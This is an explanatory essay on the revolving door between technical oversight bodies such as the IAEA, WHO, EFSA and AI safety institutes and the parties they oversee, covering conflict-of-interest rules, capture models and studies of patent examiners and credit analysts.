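# Revolving doors between international technical bodies, national governments and regulated industry

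## Who moves, between which bodies, and what a conflict of interest is

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the European Union on food risks. The contract of the head of its unit for genetically modified organisms ended on 31 March 2008. On 15 May she started as head of biotech regulatory affairs for Europe, Africa and the Middle East at a Swiss biotechnology company, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

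Such a move is commonly called the revolving door. Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023) applies the term to movement in either direction between public office and jobs in the private or voluntary sector. *Post-Public Employment*, a survey of 30 member countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it in much the same way. Both definitions concern national government, where the overseen party is usually a company. International technical bodies are intergovernmental or EU organisations whose authority rests on expert inspection, assessment or advice. They need a wider definition because some of them oversee governments. For them, the revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a body that oversees and the parties it oversees.

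The table gives one example of each direction. The last row shows a concurrent tie, in which nobody moves but a person serving the body has a paid or other interest in a party the body oversees. This raises the same worry about judgement.

| Direction | Example |
|---|---|
| Government to body | Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, became head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 2019 |
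| Body to government | Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA until November 2009, became Egypt's interim vice-president in July 2013 |
| Industry to body | The UK AI Security Institute hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Body to industry | EFSA's unit head went to a biotechnology company in May 2008 |
| Concurrent tie | Bill Crothers was the British government's chief commercial officer and, for a couple of months, also an employee of the finance company Greensill Capital |

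Some of these cases are weaker examples than others. ElBaradei took up his government post more than three years after he left the IAEA, and an inspector writing up a site visit is unlikely to have a vice-presidency in mind. More typically, an inspector or analyst goes home to work for a national nuclear authority, and such moves seldom make the news. Crothers, whose overlap Transparency International UK describes, worked for a national government, not an international body. The complainant in the EFSA case did allege that the chair of EFSA's own panel on genetically modified organisms had a concurrent tie to the International Life Sciences Institute, but the European Ombudsman declined to examine the allegation because it came up only late in his inquiry.

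The number of people who make these moves is largely unknown, even at national level. Transparency International UK counted 217 former British ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who took up roles outside government between January 2017 and June 2022. They sought official advice on 604 roles, of which 177 overlapped in subject with the person's former brief. In defence, 39 of 48 roles overlapped. According to the OECD's *Conflict of interest*, only nine member countries collect data on how often ministers move to companies in their former field, and only eight do so for the most senior civil servants.

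### Three bodies and where their doors lead

The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. States declare what material they hold and what they do with it, and inspectors verify the declarations on site, using seals, cameras and samples. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to agency figures reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency has few inspectors. *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts the total staff at about 2,560 and cites a 2010 agency paper that counted about 245 full-time inspectors.

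Under the Statute of the IAEA, the treaty that founded it, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, which has 35 member countries, according to CNN, decides whether non-compliance has occurred, calls on the state to put it right, and reports the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. So states that the agency oversees also judge compliance, while inspectors only supply the facts. The Statute also bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency. It requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, so a steady flow of people in and out is part of the design.

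The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, mostly gives advice. Its staff and its committees of outside experts review the evidence and recommend, for instance, which vaccines a country should offer and to whom. In a serious outbreak the Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency, after hearing an expert committee that meets under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on diseases that cross borders. Governments may ignore the advice. Most governments buy vaccines and antiviral drugs rather than make them, so a recommendation to stockpile a drug can be worth a great deal to its manufacturer, even though the manufacturer has no vote in WHO.

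EFSA assesses risks in food and animal feed. A company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop for food in the EU must apply for authorisation, and a panel of outside scientists at EFSA examines the application and adopts an opinion on the crop's safety. EFSA explained to the European Ombudsman that its employees run the secretariat that supports the panels but cannot sit on them, and that neither employees nor panels authorise anything. The European Commission and the member states make that decision. Most EFSA employees work on renewable five-year contracts. The agency therefore has to watch both employees, who may leave for industry, and panel members, who may have ties to industry while they serve.

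None of the three bodies takes the final decision alone, and at EFSA the experts take no part in it. This limits the damage one biased expert can do but does not remove the problem, because the people who decide rely on the technical finding and often cannot check it themselves.

The moves that matter most are those between a technical body and whoever gains from its lenient findings. At the IAEA, this is the government under inspection, which wants a clean report and is also a likely past or future employer of the inspector, through its foreign ministry, nuclear regulator or state laboratories. At EFSA, it is the company applying for approval. At WHO, it is the manufacturer, even though WHO formally advises states, so "overseen party" has to include companies whose sales depend on that advice. These are differences of emphasis, since companies run many of the reactors that IAEA inspectors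 visit, and national health ministries have their own reasons to want particular advice from WHO. Even so, a ban on shareholdings in the industry would help considerably at EFSA but rather little at the IAEA, where the interest most likely to sway an inspector is a career at home.

### Capture and conflict of interest

A body is captured when it serves one or more of the parties it oversees instead of its mandate. Capture describes an organisation, whereas a conflict of interest belongs to a person. The OECD warns that unresolved conflicts of interest may lead to private interests capturing the policy process, but either can occur without the other. A panel member with shares in an applicant has a conflict, but the rest of the panel may outvote her. A body whose staff have no outside interests may still come to share the industry's views if the industry is its only source of data. A finding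 that pleases a company does not show capture, because the finding may be correct.

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from the OECD's (2003) guidelines for national civil services. Public officials have a conflict of interest when they have "private-capacity interests which could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". The word "could" means that nobody needs to show that the interest changed a decision. If it did, the guidelines treat the case as misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

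The guidelines then separate three situations, which a toxicologist on a food-safety panel can illustrate:

- She has an actual conflict if she owns shares in a company whose sweetener is now before her panel.
- She has a potential conflict if she owns the same shares but sits on a panel that deals only with plant diseases. Nothing is wrong today, but a conflict would arise if she moved to the panel on sweeteners.
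- She has an apparent conflict, also called a perceived one, if she sold the shares years ago and an old register still lists them. Outsiders have reason to suspect an influence that does not in fact exist.

An apparent conflict of interest is a real problem for a technical body, because the body has little besides its credibility to persuade anyone to follow its findings. The European Ombudsman reasoned similarly that EFSA's mission suffers both when it tolerates actual conflicts and when it appears not to have properly assessed a possible one.

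Besides money, the OECD counts family ties, personal affiliations and otherwise legitimate private activity as interests where they could reasonably be thought likely to sway the official. It also notes that an official who negotiates a future job before leaving office is widely considered to have a conflict of interest already. The person's official work ends with the move, so any favour done through it for the new employer came earlier, when the job was a hope or an offer. The risks after the move are different, and include privileged access to former colleagues and the use of confidential information, according to Transparency International UK, which draws on a British standards committee.

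### Four instruments

Bodies that want to keep the expertise and limit the risk have four main tools, and most rules combine several of them.

A **declaration of interests** is a written statement of every tie that could affect, or seem to affect, a person's judgement. EFSA's *Trusted science* sets out a demanding version. Experts declare their current activities and those of the past five years, including investments, employment, research funding, patents and occasional consultancy. They renew the declaration at least once a year and state any new interest aloud at the start of each meeting. EFSA's staff then compare the interests with the task of the expert's group. As the OECD stresses in its guidelines, declaring a conflict does not resolve it, because somebody still has to act on the declaration. Somebody also has to check it, and the responsible authority had verified more than 60%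 of the declarations filed over two years in only 8 of 26 countries that the OECD surveyed.

**Recusal** means standing aside from a particular case because of a tie to a party in it. At EFSA, an expert with a conflict on one agenda item stays out of that discussion, and the minutes record the recusal. Recusal suits ties that rarely come up. If an expert would have to step aside often, the OECD guidelines suggest a change of duties instead.

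A **term limit** caps the number of years a person may serve at a body. It is meant to give staff less time to grow close to those they oversee, and to bring in newcomers with fresh knowledge. The IAEA applies such a limit to most of its professional staff under its rotation policy. The drawback is that everyone who has to leave needs another employer.

A **cooling-off period** is a set time after leaving one side during which a person may not take certain work on the other. A duty to give notice is weaker. For example, the EU staff rules that applied to EFSA's unit head, as the European Ombudsman described them, required former staff to report any new occupation they intended to take up within two years of leaving. The agency could then forbid the job or attach conditions if it was related to the person's last three years of work and could conflict with the agency's legitimate interests.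 If the agency did not respond within 30 working days, the rules treated this as consent.

Declaration and recusal apply while a person is in post, and a cooling-off period applies after they leave. The cooling-off period may also make them less tempted to do favours while in post, because it delays the reward. None of the three covers a hope of a future job that the person has not yet discussed with anyone.

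### Who does comparable work on AI

In AI, the organizations being overseen are the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. An AI inspector is someone who tests or audits a lab's models or practices for a public or independent body. Most of the public bodies are national and were set up recently.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government. Its stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of advanced AI. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, including those useful for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons. Labs voluntarily let it test some models before release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. It openly recruits from the labs and presents these hires as a strength.

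The UK AI Security Institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their April 2024 agreement provided for transfers of expert staff, which would move people from one overseer to another rather than to a lab.

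The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and impose fines. Private evaluators such as METR, a Californian non-profit, also test frontier models, but only when the developers agree.

No international AI inspectorate exists. States have authorized the IAEA to inspect nuclear material, but they have given no comparable body the right to inspect AI labs or one another's AI work. Among the closest candidates, the EU's AI Office has legal powers over any lab that puts its models on the EU market, wherever the lab is based, but the office answers only to the EU. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together national bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, to compare methods, but it gives nobody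 a right to inspect labs. In July 2025 the institute reported on a joint international exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to review research.

For AI inspectors, as for EFSA staff, the job moves that matter are those between the inspectorate and companies. If an international inspectorate checked whether states kept an agreement on AI, its staff would also move between the inspectorate and governments, as IAEA staff do, and they could have reasons to please both companies and governments.

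## The two main views: movement corrupts oversight, or movement makes it competent

Some people think that movement through the revolving door biases a body's judgement towards the parties it oversees, while others think that a body without such movement would not understand what it was inspecting. They disagree mainly about whether a reason to please an overseen party actually softens an inspector's findings. Both arguments developed around national regulators and the companies they regulate, so parts of them fit EFSA better than they fit the IAEA.

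### How movement could corrupt oversight

In 2012 Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman on behalf of his group, Greenpeace's EU unit, LobbyControl and Spinwatch. They argued that the European Commission hardly enforced its own rules on staff who left for industry or came from it. The complaint lists four risks identified by Transparency International. An official may favour companies that might later hire her. She may be too sympathetic to an industry because she used to work in it. After she leaves, she may press former colleagues to favour her new employer, or use what she learned in office to frustrate the institution she served.

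Economists have focused mostly on the hope of a later job, which they treat as a problem of hidden information. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the field using a model with three parties. A government wants to regulate a company but cannot see something important about it, such as its true costs, so it employs a regulator to find out. If she discovers something the company would rather hide, the company gains by rewarding her for reporting that she found nothing, and the government cannot tell this report from an honest one. A food-safety panel or a nuclear inspectorate is in the same position as the regulator whenever the people who act on its findings cannot repeat its work.

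The reward need not be cash. Where open bribes are too dangerous, a company can offer the regulator a later job that pays more than she could earn elsewhere, which Brezis and Weiss (1997) call an implicit bribe. The company will want to do this whenever lax regulation brings it more profit than the job costs. In their model a higher salary at the agency does not help, because the regulator draws it whatever she reports. (It would help if she stood to lose it, but then somebody has to catch her.)

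Companies and regulators can also exchange jobs for leniency without discussing it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) model a relationship in which companies reward leniency by custom. If a company regularly hires regulators who went easy on it, those still in post can infer that leniency may be rewarded again. An earlier version of the paper explains that an open revolving door makes this easier because each hire publicly signals the company's willingness to reward leniency. None of this makes capture inevitable, though. Summing up a volume of studies on capture, Moss and Carpenter conclude that it is neither absolute nor uniform, and that the evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme accounts of it.

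A shared outlook can influence oversight without any bargain or calculation. Someone who spent ten years running a plant knows why the paperwork is late and which alarms usually mean nothing, so she may accept an explanation that an outsider would question. She may be right to, but she cannot easily tell whether she is using her experience or being lenient towards people like herself. Declarations of interests disclose her old job but not the habit of mind she brought from it, and a cooling-off period does not change that habit.

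Officials can give their new employers privileged access to government after they move. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, studied the first job taken by every Japanese civil servant who left government over about a decade. Senior officials from the elite economic ministries tended to join companies. Incerti found that these companies received more government loans in the following years than similar companies that had made no such hire. Lower-ranking officials more often joined non-profit organisations linked to the ministries. The organisations where they became directors won larger government contracts, and the contract figures showed accounting irregularities that Incerti did not find at comparable non-profits.

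These effects are substantial, but they concern ministries that hand out money, not inspectorates. Japanese officials are also mostly generalists. Incerti's interviewees valued former officials for their connections and often thought they lacked technical or managerial skill. A company that hires a former toxicologist or nuclear inspector may just want their technical expertise, in which case access may matter much less.

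The last mechanism is inside knowledge. A former inspector knows how her old agency chooses which sites to visit, which discrepancies it questions and how much evidence it wants before it reports a violation. She can help an employer prepare for inspections without sharing confidential documents. In one case in the complaint, an official who had worked on mergers for six years in the Commission's competition department became associate director for competition at the consultancy Avisa Partners. He asked for the Commission's permission six months after starting the new job.

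Corporate Europe Observatory's *Commission's Refusal to Block Revolving Door triggers Ombudsman Complaint* (2012) accused the Commission of failing to stop former employees "selling their knowledge and influence to industry". The ten cases it cited are good evidence that the Commission applied its rules carelessly, but much weaker evidence that anyone bent a decision. The complaint more or less concedes this when it describes capture as so subtle that it is hard to prove. Four years later the group was more certain, and its *CEO welcomes persistence of Ombudsman in investigating Commission’s revolving doors* (2016) describes it as "obvious" that the revolving door supports the corporate capture of the Commission. If capture is hard to prove, the lack of proven cases is weak evidence against it, but a long list of job moves does not establish it either.

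### How movement could make it competent

Reiss (2014) objects that such arguments usually start by presuming that close relations between regulators and industry are bad. She argues that "capture" is a negative label and that the presumption makes it harder to work out what good policy would be. Regulators' work requires some closeness to industry. To judge whether a plant's records are plausible, an inspector has to understand how the plant runs, and most people with that knowledge have worked in a plant.

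Even the critics accept some of this. The European Ombudsman, in a later inquiry into the Commission's revolving doors, described the risks but also noted that recruits from the private sector bring "up-to-date technical knowledge" into the EU civil service. A body that recruits experts once and keeps them for thirty years will slowly lose the expertise it hired them for, because technical knowledge goes out of date. It can either train its staff or keep recruiting, which requires some existing staff to leave.

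In *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, Che (1995) gives two reasons why the hope of an industry job can make a regulator better at her present one. First, she has cause to learn how the industry operates, which also helps her regulate it. Second, she may regulate more aggressively to show her ability to future employers. They cannot observe her skill directly, but they can see its results, such as when she finds a fault in the accounts that three earlier examiners missed.

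Che adds a third argument, that the possibility of collusion can itself make regulators more diligent. A regulator can only sell her silence if she has found something the firm wants hidden, so the prospect of a secret deal gives her a reason to look harder. Because some deals fall through, the government receives some findings it would otherwise have missed. This trade-off could be tolerable for a government that wants to know a utility's costs, but it is a poor one for a nuclear inspectorate, where a single suppressed finding could be critical.

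*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) examines how the revolving door affects a regulated company's incentive to invest. A power company that builds a plant needs fair prices for decades, but once it has spent the money, a regulator can force prices down. Salant models the company and the regulator as players who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions. If managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end at the same time, the company has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the possibility of later jobs can strengthen that incentive, because each side still has something to gain or lose from how it treats the other.

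Salant's mechanism is nearly the same as the one De Chiara and Schwarz worry about. In both, a long relationship lets two parties cooperate without a contract, and whether that is good depends on what they cooperate on. The public benefits from stable prices that encourage investment. But an inspector should not adjust her findings to how well a company has treated her, so Salant's result supports movement between inspectorates and industry less than its wide citation in this debate might suggest.

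Recruitment is a more practical argument, and probably the one that heads of agencies care about most. Governments often pay experts less than industry does, and a good job later makes up some of the difference. According to Incerti, Japanese ministries find posts even for officials no company wants, partly to assure recruits that a badly paid career will be worth it. He also quotes the head of the British government's legal department, who is "all in favor of the so-called revolving door" because it helps her recruit. A ban removes the prospect of a later industry job for honest and dishonest candidates alike. It also restricts the right to work, which the European Ombudsman treats as fundamental.

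*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), an early study of Australian nursing home inspectors, gives some support to both views. It found that "capture" was three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes to enforcement. Hopes of a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, but past jobs there did not.

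These attitudes fit the critics' view, but neither they nor the inspectors' past and hoped-for jobs explained much of how tough the inspectors were in practice. An inspector could sympathise with a home and still report its violations. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on her career, and that barring people from moving to or from the industry is a flawed policy.

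They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. This would fit Che's account if companies hired them for their record, but it would equally fit inspectors quitting because they were tired of fighting. Either way, the agency is left with the softer inspectors, which counts against the view that departures are harmless. The study covered only nursing homes in one country, so its findings may not apply to nuclear plants or genetically modified crops. It does establish that inspectors' attitudes don't always match how they enforce the rules, so a survey showing that inspectors like the industry does not show that they are lenient with it.

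### The inspector's choice in numbers

A simple model based on the idea of the implicit bribe helps show where the two views differ. In it, one inspector is deciding whether to be lenient with a company.

- Expected gain = (change in her chance of being hired) × (pay gap per year) × (years in the new job)
- Expected cost = (chance of detection) × (penalty)

An agency official who cares only about money goes easy on a company when she expects to gain more than she loses. In an invented example, the agency pays her 100 a year and the company would pay her 400. She would stay at the company for five years, so the job would bring her an extra 300 a year, or 1,500 in total. If one lenient finding raises her chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, it is worth a tenth of that total to her, or 150, which is a year and a half of her agency salary.

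Now suppose the agency has a 5% chance of detecting the favour. The penalty has to exceed 3,000, or thirty years of agency pay, to deter her, because 5% of 3,000 is 150. If dismissal cost her five years' salary, or 500, the expected loss would be only 25. With dismissal as the only penalty, the agency would need a better than 30% chance of detection to deter her. It is unlikely to have that, since it would have to show both that the finding was too lenient and that she knew it.

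A cooling-off period reduces what the inspector stands to gain from leniency. Suppose she has to wait one year, unpaid, before she joins the company. Over the same five years she earns 400 in each of the other four, or 1,600 in total, compared with 500 if she had stayed at the agency. The company job is now worth 1,100 more than staying, so the lenient finding is worth 110 instead of 150. Each further unpaid year takes off another 40. With a wait of three years and nine months, the company job is worth no more than staying, so she has no financial reason to be lenient.

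These figures assume that the wait comes out of her five years at the company. If she would still work there for five full years afterwards, she loses only one year's agency salary, and the gain falls to 140. The rule therefore affects an inspector close to retirement more than one who is 35.

The model ignores that most inspectors presumably care about doing the job properly, and that some would not distort a finding for any salary. It also covers only the hope of a job. It omits shared outlook, which involves no calculation, and the harm from access and inside knowledge, which comes after the move, when the inspector no longer makes findings. A cooling-off period may still reduce that harm, because contacts are lost and knowledge of procedures becomes outdated.

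### If strictness gets her the job

The example depends on the assumption that leniency helps the inspector get hired. The company may instead want people who find what others miss, as Che argues. If a strict and well-documented finding raises her chance of being hired by 10 points, the same arithmetic makes strictness worth 150 to her, and the agency needs no penalty to keep her honest. The unpaid year would then cut this reward to 110, so the rule would weaken a good incentive by more than a quarter, as it did the temptation to be lenient.

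The two views differ on whether a lenient finding raises or lowers an inspector's chance of being hired, even when their supporters agree on the pay gap, the years involved and the odds of detection. Statistical studies of regulators have tried to measure this effect, and some results support each view.

The answer may differ from place to place. Suppose a lenient finding makes the inspected company 10 points likelier to hire the inspector, but makes each of three rivals 5 points less likely to, because they conclude that she missed something. Leniency then lowers her overall chance of a job by about 5 points. It would raise that chance if the rivals could not see her work, or if there were no rivals. So Che's argument should hold best where many employers compete for inspectors and can judge their findings, and worst where one employer dominates and the findings are confidential. An inspector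 whose only realistic employer at home is her own government's nuclear authority is much closer to the second situation than a bank examiner in a large financial centre is.

The prospect of an industry job may also have almost no effect on enforcement. The Australian inspectors who hoped for industry jobs had softer attitudes but enforced the rules about as firmly as their colleagues. Perhaps one inspection made too little difference to anyone's job prospects, or colleagues and written standards left inspectors little room to be lenient. If so, rules restricting moves to industry would deter recruits and bring the agency very little benefit.

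Strict inspectors are not necessarily accurate. An inspector who wants to impress may report trivial faults or treat an honest mistake as concealment, and at the IAEA a false alarm could set off an international dispute. Regulators may also profit from complex rules. *Red Tape*, a working paper on the revolving door, models a regulator who writes complicated rules because companies will later pay for someone who knows the loopholes. In this model, the regulator creates less red tape when the cooling-off period is longer. A waiting period can therefore do some good even where leniency is not the problem. However, this applies mainly to people who write rules, and many inspectors only apply them.

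De Chiara and Schwarz suggest a way to keep the incentive to be strict while removing the incentive to be lenient. In their model, it is usually more efficient to allow later employment on conditions that depend on what the regulator reported than to ban it altogether. For example, an agency might let an inspector join a company only if her report had gone against it, so that she could still be rewarded for a strict finding but not for leniency. However, the model's regulator files one report about one company, while a real inspector may file dozens, some favourable and some not. The condition would also give her a reason to find fault with any company she wanted to work for.

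A lifetime ban can also deter people from applying to the agency. Suppose a candidate thinks she has a 30% chance of moving to the company after five years at the agency. If the move would be worth 1,500 to her, the ban takes away a chance worth 450. To compensate her, the agency would have to pay her 90 more in each of the five years, nearly doubling her salary. These numbers are invented too, and the example is an argument against the ban only if the agency can neither find the money nor find good people who never wanted to leave. But the pay gap that makes a lenient finding tempting also makes a ban expensive, so the agencies with the most reason to impose a ban will also find it hardest to recruit afterwards.

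### Trust without a bent decision

A body can lose trust even if all its findings are right. The European Ombudsman noted that people may suspect public servants of being influenced by the prospect of future jobs, or of profiting from their old ones. Transparency International EU's *Revolving Doors* mentions that José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, moved to the bank Goldman Sachs. The organisation accepts that staff exchanges between the public and private sectors can bring very good results, but still thinks the revolving door can undermine trust in the EU, whether the conflicts of interest are real or only perceived.

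This concern holds whether the model predicts that hoping for an industry job makes inspectors stricter or more lenient. Even if such inspectors were proven to be stricter than their colleagues, a government facing an unwelcome finding could still point to an inspector's former employer and question her loyalties. The attack is easy to make whatever she finds, since critics could accuse a former company engineer of loyalty if she clears her old employer or of bearing a grudge if she finds fault with it.

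Still, protecting trust does not justify every restriction. A panel of people with no ties and little experience may look clean, but it will lose credibility if it misses something. Some suspicions are also unfounded, and a body that gives up a good expert whenever someone voices one lets its critics choose its staff. The trust argument is strongest for measures that sacrifice little expertise, such as publishing declarations and explaining why a particular move was allowed, and weaker for excluding people altogether.

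### The disputed questions

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and on each the two views lead to different expectations.

| Question | If movement mainly corrupts | If movement mainly makes oversight competent |
|---|---|---|
| Do job prospects soften inspectors? | Those who hope to join an overseen party find less fault with it | They find as much or more, because employers value skill |
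| Do ties change advice? | Advisers with ties to a manufacturer favour its products | They advise much as equally expert colleagues without ties would |
| Does strict exclusion leave enough experts? | Enough good scientists without ties are available | The rules shut out many of the people who know the subject best |
| Do fixed terms protect a body? | Staff leave before they grow too close to those they oversee | Staff leave just as they become really useful |
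| Do exit rules work? | They delay the reward and let contacts and inside knowledge go stale | They put off good candidates and weaken the reward for good work |

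## Whether the prospect of a job makes inspectors lenient

Bien and Prasad (2016) followed up 55 medical reviewers who had assessed cancer drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen later worked or consulted for the biopharmaceutical industry. The Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, made a similar count for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, cited in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, some within days of leaving.

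Neither count shows that anyone did a favour. The figure of 15 out of 55 would be the same if those 15 had been the agency's strictest reviewers. Cancer specialists who leave a drug regulator also have few employers to choose from, so it isn't surprising that many join the drug industry. To find bias, a researcher needs to know what each reviewer decided, which company the decision concerned, and what another reviewer would have decided in the same case. Few agencies produce records that allow this comparison, which is why the best studies cover patents and credit ratings rather than drugs or nuclear plants.

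### Favour, agreement or ability

A researcher who has the inspectors' decisions may find that they gave better reports to the companies they later joined. This could happen even if no inspector ever changed a finding to get a job. A company may have recruited inspectors who already agreed with it, or it may have deserved its good reports. An inspector may also have happened to see the company's best work, come to admire it, and applied for a job there.

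The opposite finding, that companies mostly hire strict inspectors, is just as hard to interpret. The hope of a job may have made those inspectors strict, as Che argues, or the companies may be hiring the ablest people, who would have found more faults anyway.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, express the problem as an equation. For a given examiner and a given firm,

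*y* = θ*x* + η + ε

Here *y* is how favourably the examiner treats the firm, and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms are what she thinks the firm deserves, with η covering reasons that may also make her want the job, such as admiration for the firm's work, and ε covering reasons unrelated to wanting the job. Capture means θ is greater than zero, so wanting the job makes her more lenient even when the merits are the same.

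Nobody can observe *x* directly, so researchers treat the job an inspector later takes as a sign of what she wanted. But if she admires a firm (η), she will tend both to approve its applications and to join it, so the two will be correlated even if θ is zero.

### Patent examiners and the law firms they join

Tabakovic and Wollmann tried to isolate the effect of job prospects on leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and nearly all the examiners who leave for the private sector join one of these firms. After two years an examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, whereas a new patent attorney could make as much as $160,000. The cover sheet on the office's letters names both the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who the other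 is. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a formality.

The data cover just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015, of which 63% led to a patent. To see how the main comparison works, suppose one examiner grants 68% of the applications she sees, and examiners in general grant 66% of those from a certain law firm. If she treats that firm like any other, she should grant about 71% of its applications, which is the overall 63%, plus 5 points because she is more generous than average and 3 because the firm's applications are better than average. If she grants 80% and later joins the firm, the extra 9 points need another explanation.

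With allowances of this kind for both the examiner and the firm, the real gap averaged 8.5 percentage points. With fewer allowances, it was as high as 11.9 points. In relative terms, examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

This comparison shows that generous examiners or good firms do not account for the whole gap, but the examiner might still have particularly liked the firm that later hired her. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at nearby firms that had never hired the examiner, since someone who ends up at a law firm in Chicago has probably considered others in the area. After dropping every application from the actual employer, they found that examiners' grant rates were also about 5 points higher for other firms in the same postcode. These firms did not recruit the examiner, so a habit of recruiting sympathetic examiners cannot explain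 the higher rate.

They then compared years of weak and strong private-sector job growth. The extra leniency towards later employers averaged 7.4 points in the weak years and 16 in the strong ones. Leniency that came only from liking a firm's work would presumably not vary with the job market, so the difference suggests that job prospects played a part.

One test uses the location of examiners' universities. Examiners who left the patent office tended to join firms near where they had studied, so a university's location indicates where an examiner might want to work, and examiners chose their universities before seeing any firm's applications. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the office did not. This preference is therefore unlikely to come from a run of good applications, or from examiners in general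 favouring their home region. However, the examiners who left may simply have felt more loyal to home than those who stayed.

If the extra patents reflect leniency, they should also be of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured quality by how often later patents cited them, and found that patents granted to an examiner's later employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations. Examiners could not have produced this pattern by picking easy cases, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group. The wording of the patents also suggests leniency. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's broadest claim, which narrows what the owner can stop others from doing. When the applicant's law firm later hired the examiner, the claim gained 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words, although errors in the text data make this result less reliable.

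Citations are an imperfect measure of whether an examiner should have granted a patent, because they reflect how much later inventors built on it. Court rulings would be better, but too few patents reach a judgment. In some models, the drop in citations for other firms in the same postcode is too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, the tests depend on different assumptions and mostly agree, and together they are the best evidence that the prospect of a job can make an official more lenient.

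Tabakovic and Wollmann do not show that leniency got anyone a job. They stress that it need not be the main reason firms hire particular examiners, and that no explicit bargain is necessary. An examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job may just want to avoid annoying it.

On average, patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners may have been better than average at the job, except when a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this, but a very similar pattern appears among credit analysts.

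### Credit analysts

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Like public inspectors, their analysts judge organisations that may later employ them. Their ratings are easier to check than a patent examiner's decisions, because several agencies often rate the same borrower and later events show which ratings were too high.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies, which should also have noticed any real improvement in a company's finances. A gap that opens only in the departing analyst's ratings therefore suggests a favour. They found such a gap before the analysts moved, but none for the other companies that the same analysts rated.

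Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts' ratings of a company they were about to join became less informative when compared with market measures of the company's credit quality. If the analysts were seeing strengths that others missed because they knew the company unusually well, their ratings should have become more informative. The effect on ratings was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. On the same scale, their own result for patents is about 18% to 25%. The comparison is rough because a rating has many steps and a patent decision has only two outcomes.

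A study of analysts who joined companies they had rated leaves out those who worked hard in the hope of a job elsewhere. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) includes them. It traces the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised products between 2000 and 2009. To create such a product, a bank bundles loans such as mortgages and sells shares of the bundle to investors, which requires a good rating. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold these products.

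Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how far Moody's later had to change her ratings. A separate team made these changes, so the analyst could not protect her own record. Among analysts who had rated the same type of product at the same time, those who were one standard deviation more accurate than their colleagues were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of the banks. The average chance in any period was about 7%, so this is an increase of 78%.

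The evidence so far could simply mean that banks hire the best analysts. To test whether the prospect of a job also changed how analysts worked, Kempf looked at events outside their control that affected their chances of being hired, such as a sudden change in banks' demand for staff or the departure of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products. She compared each analyst's accuracy at different times and estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved it by 38% to 44%.

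That is a very large effect, and the estimate relies on these events having affected accuracy only through the analysts' job prospects. A banking boom could also have changed the products they were rating. An earlier draft of *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. When more banks were about to enter a market, accuracy improved mainly among the analysts most likely to change careers, whereas a change in the products should have affected all analysts.

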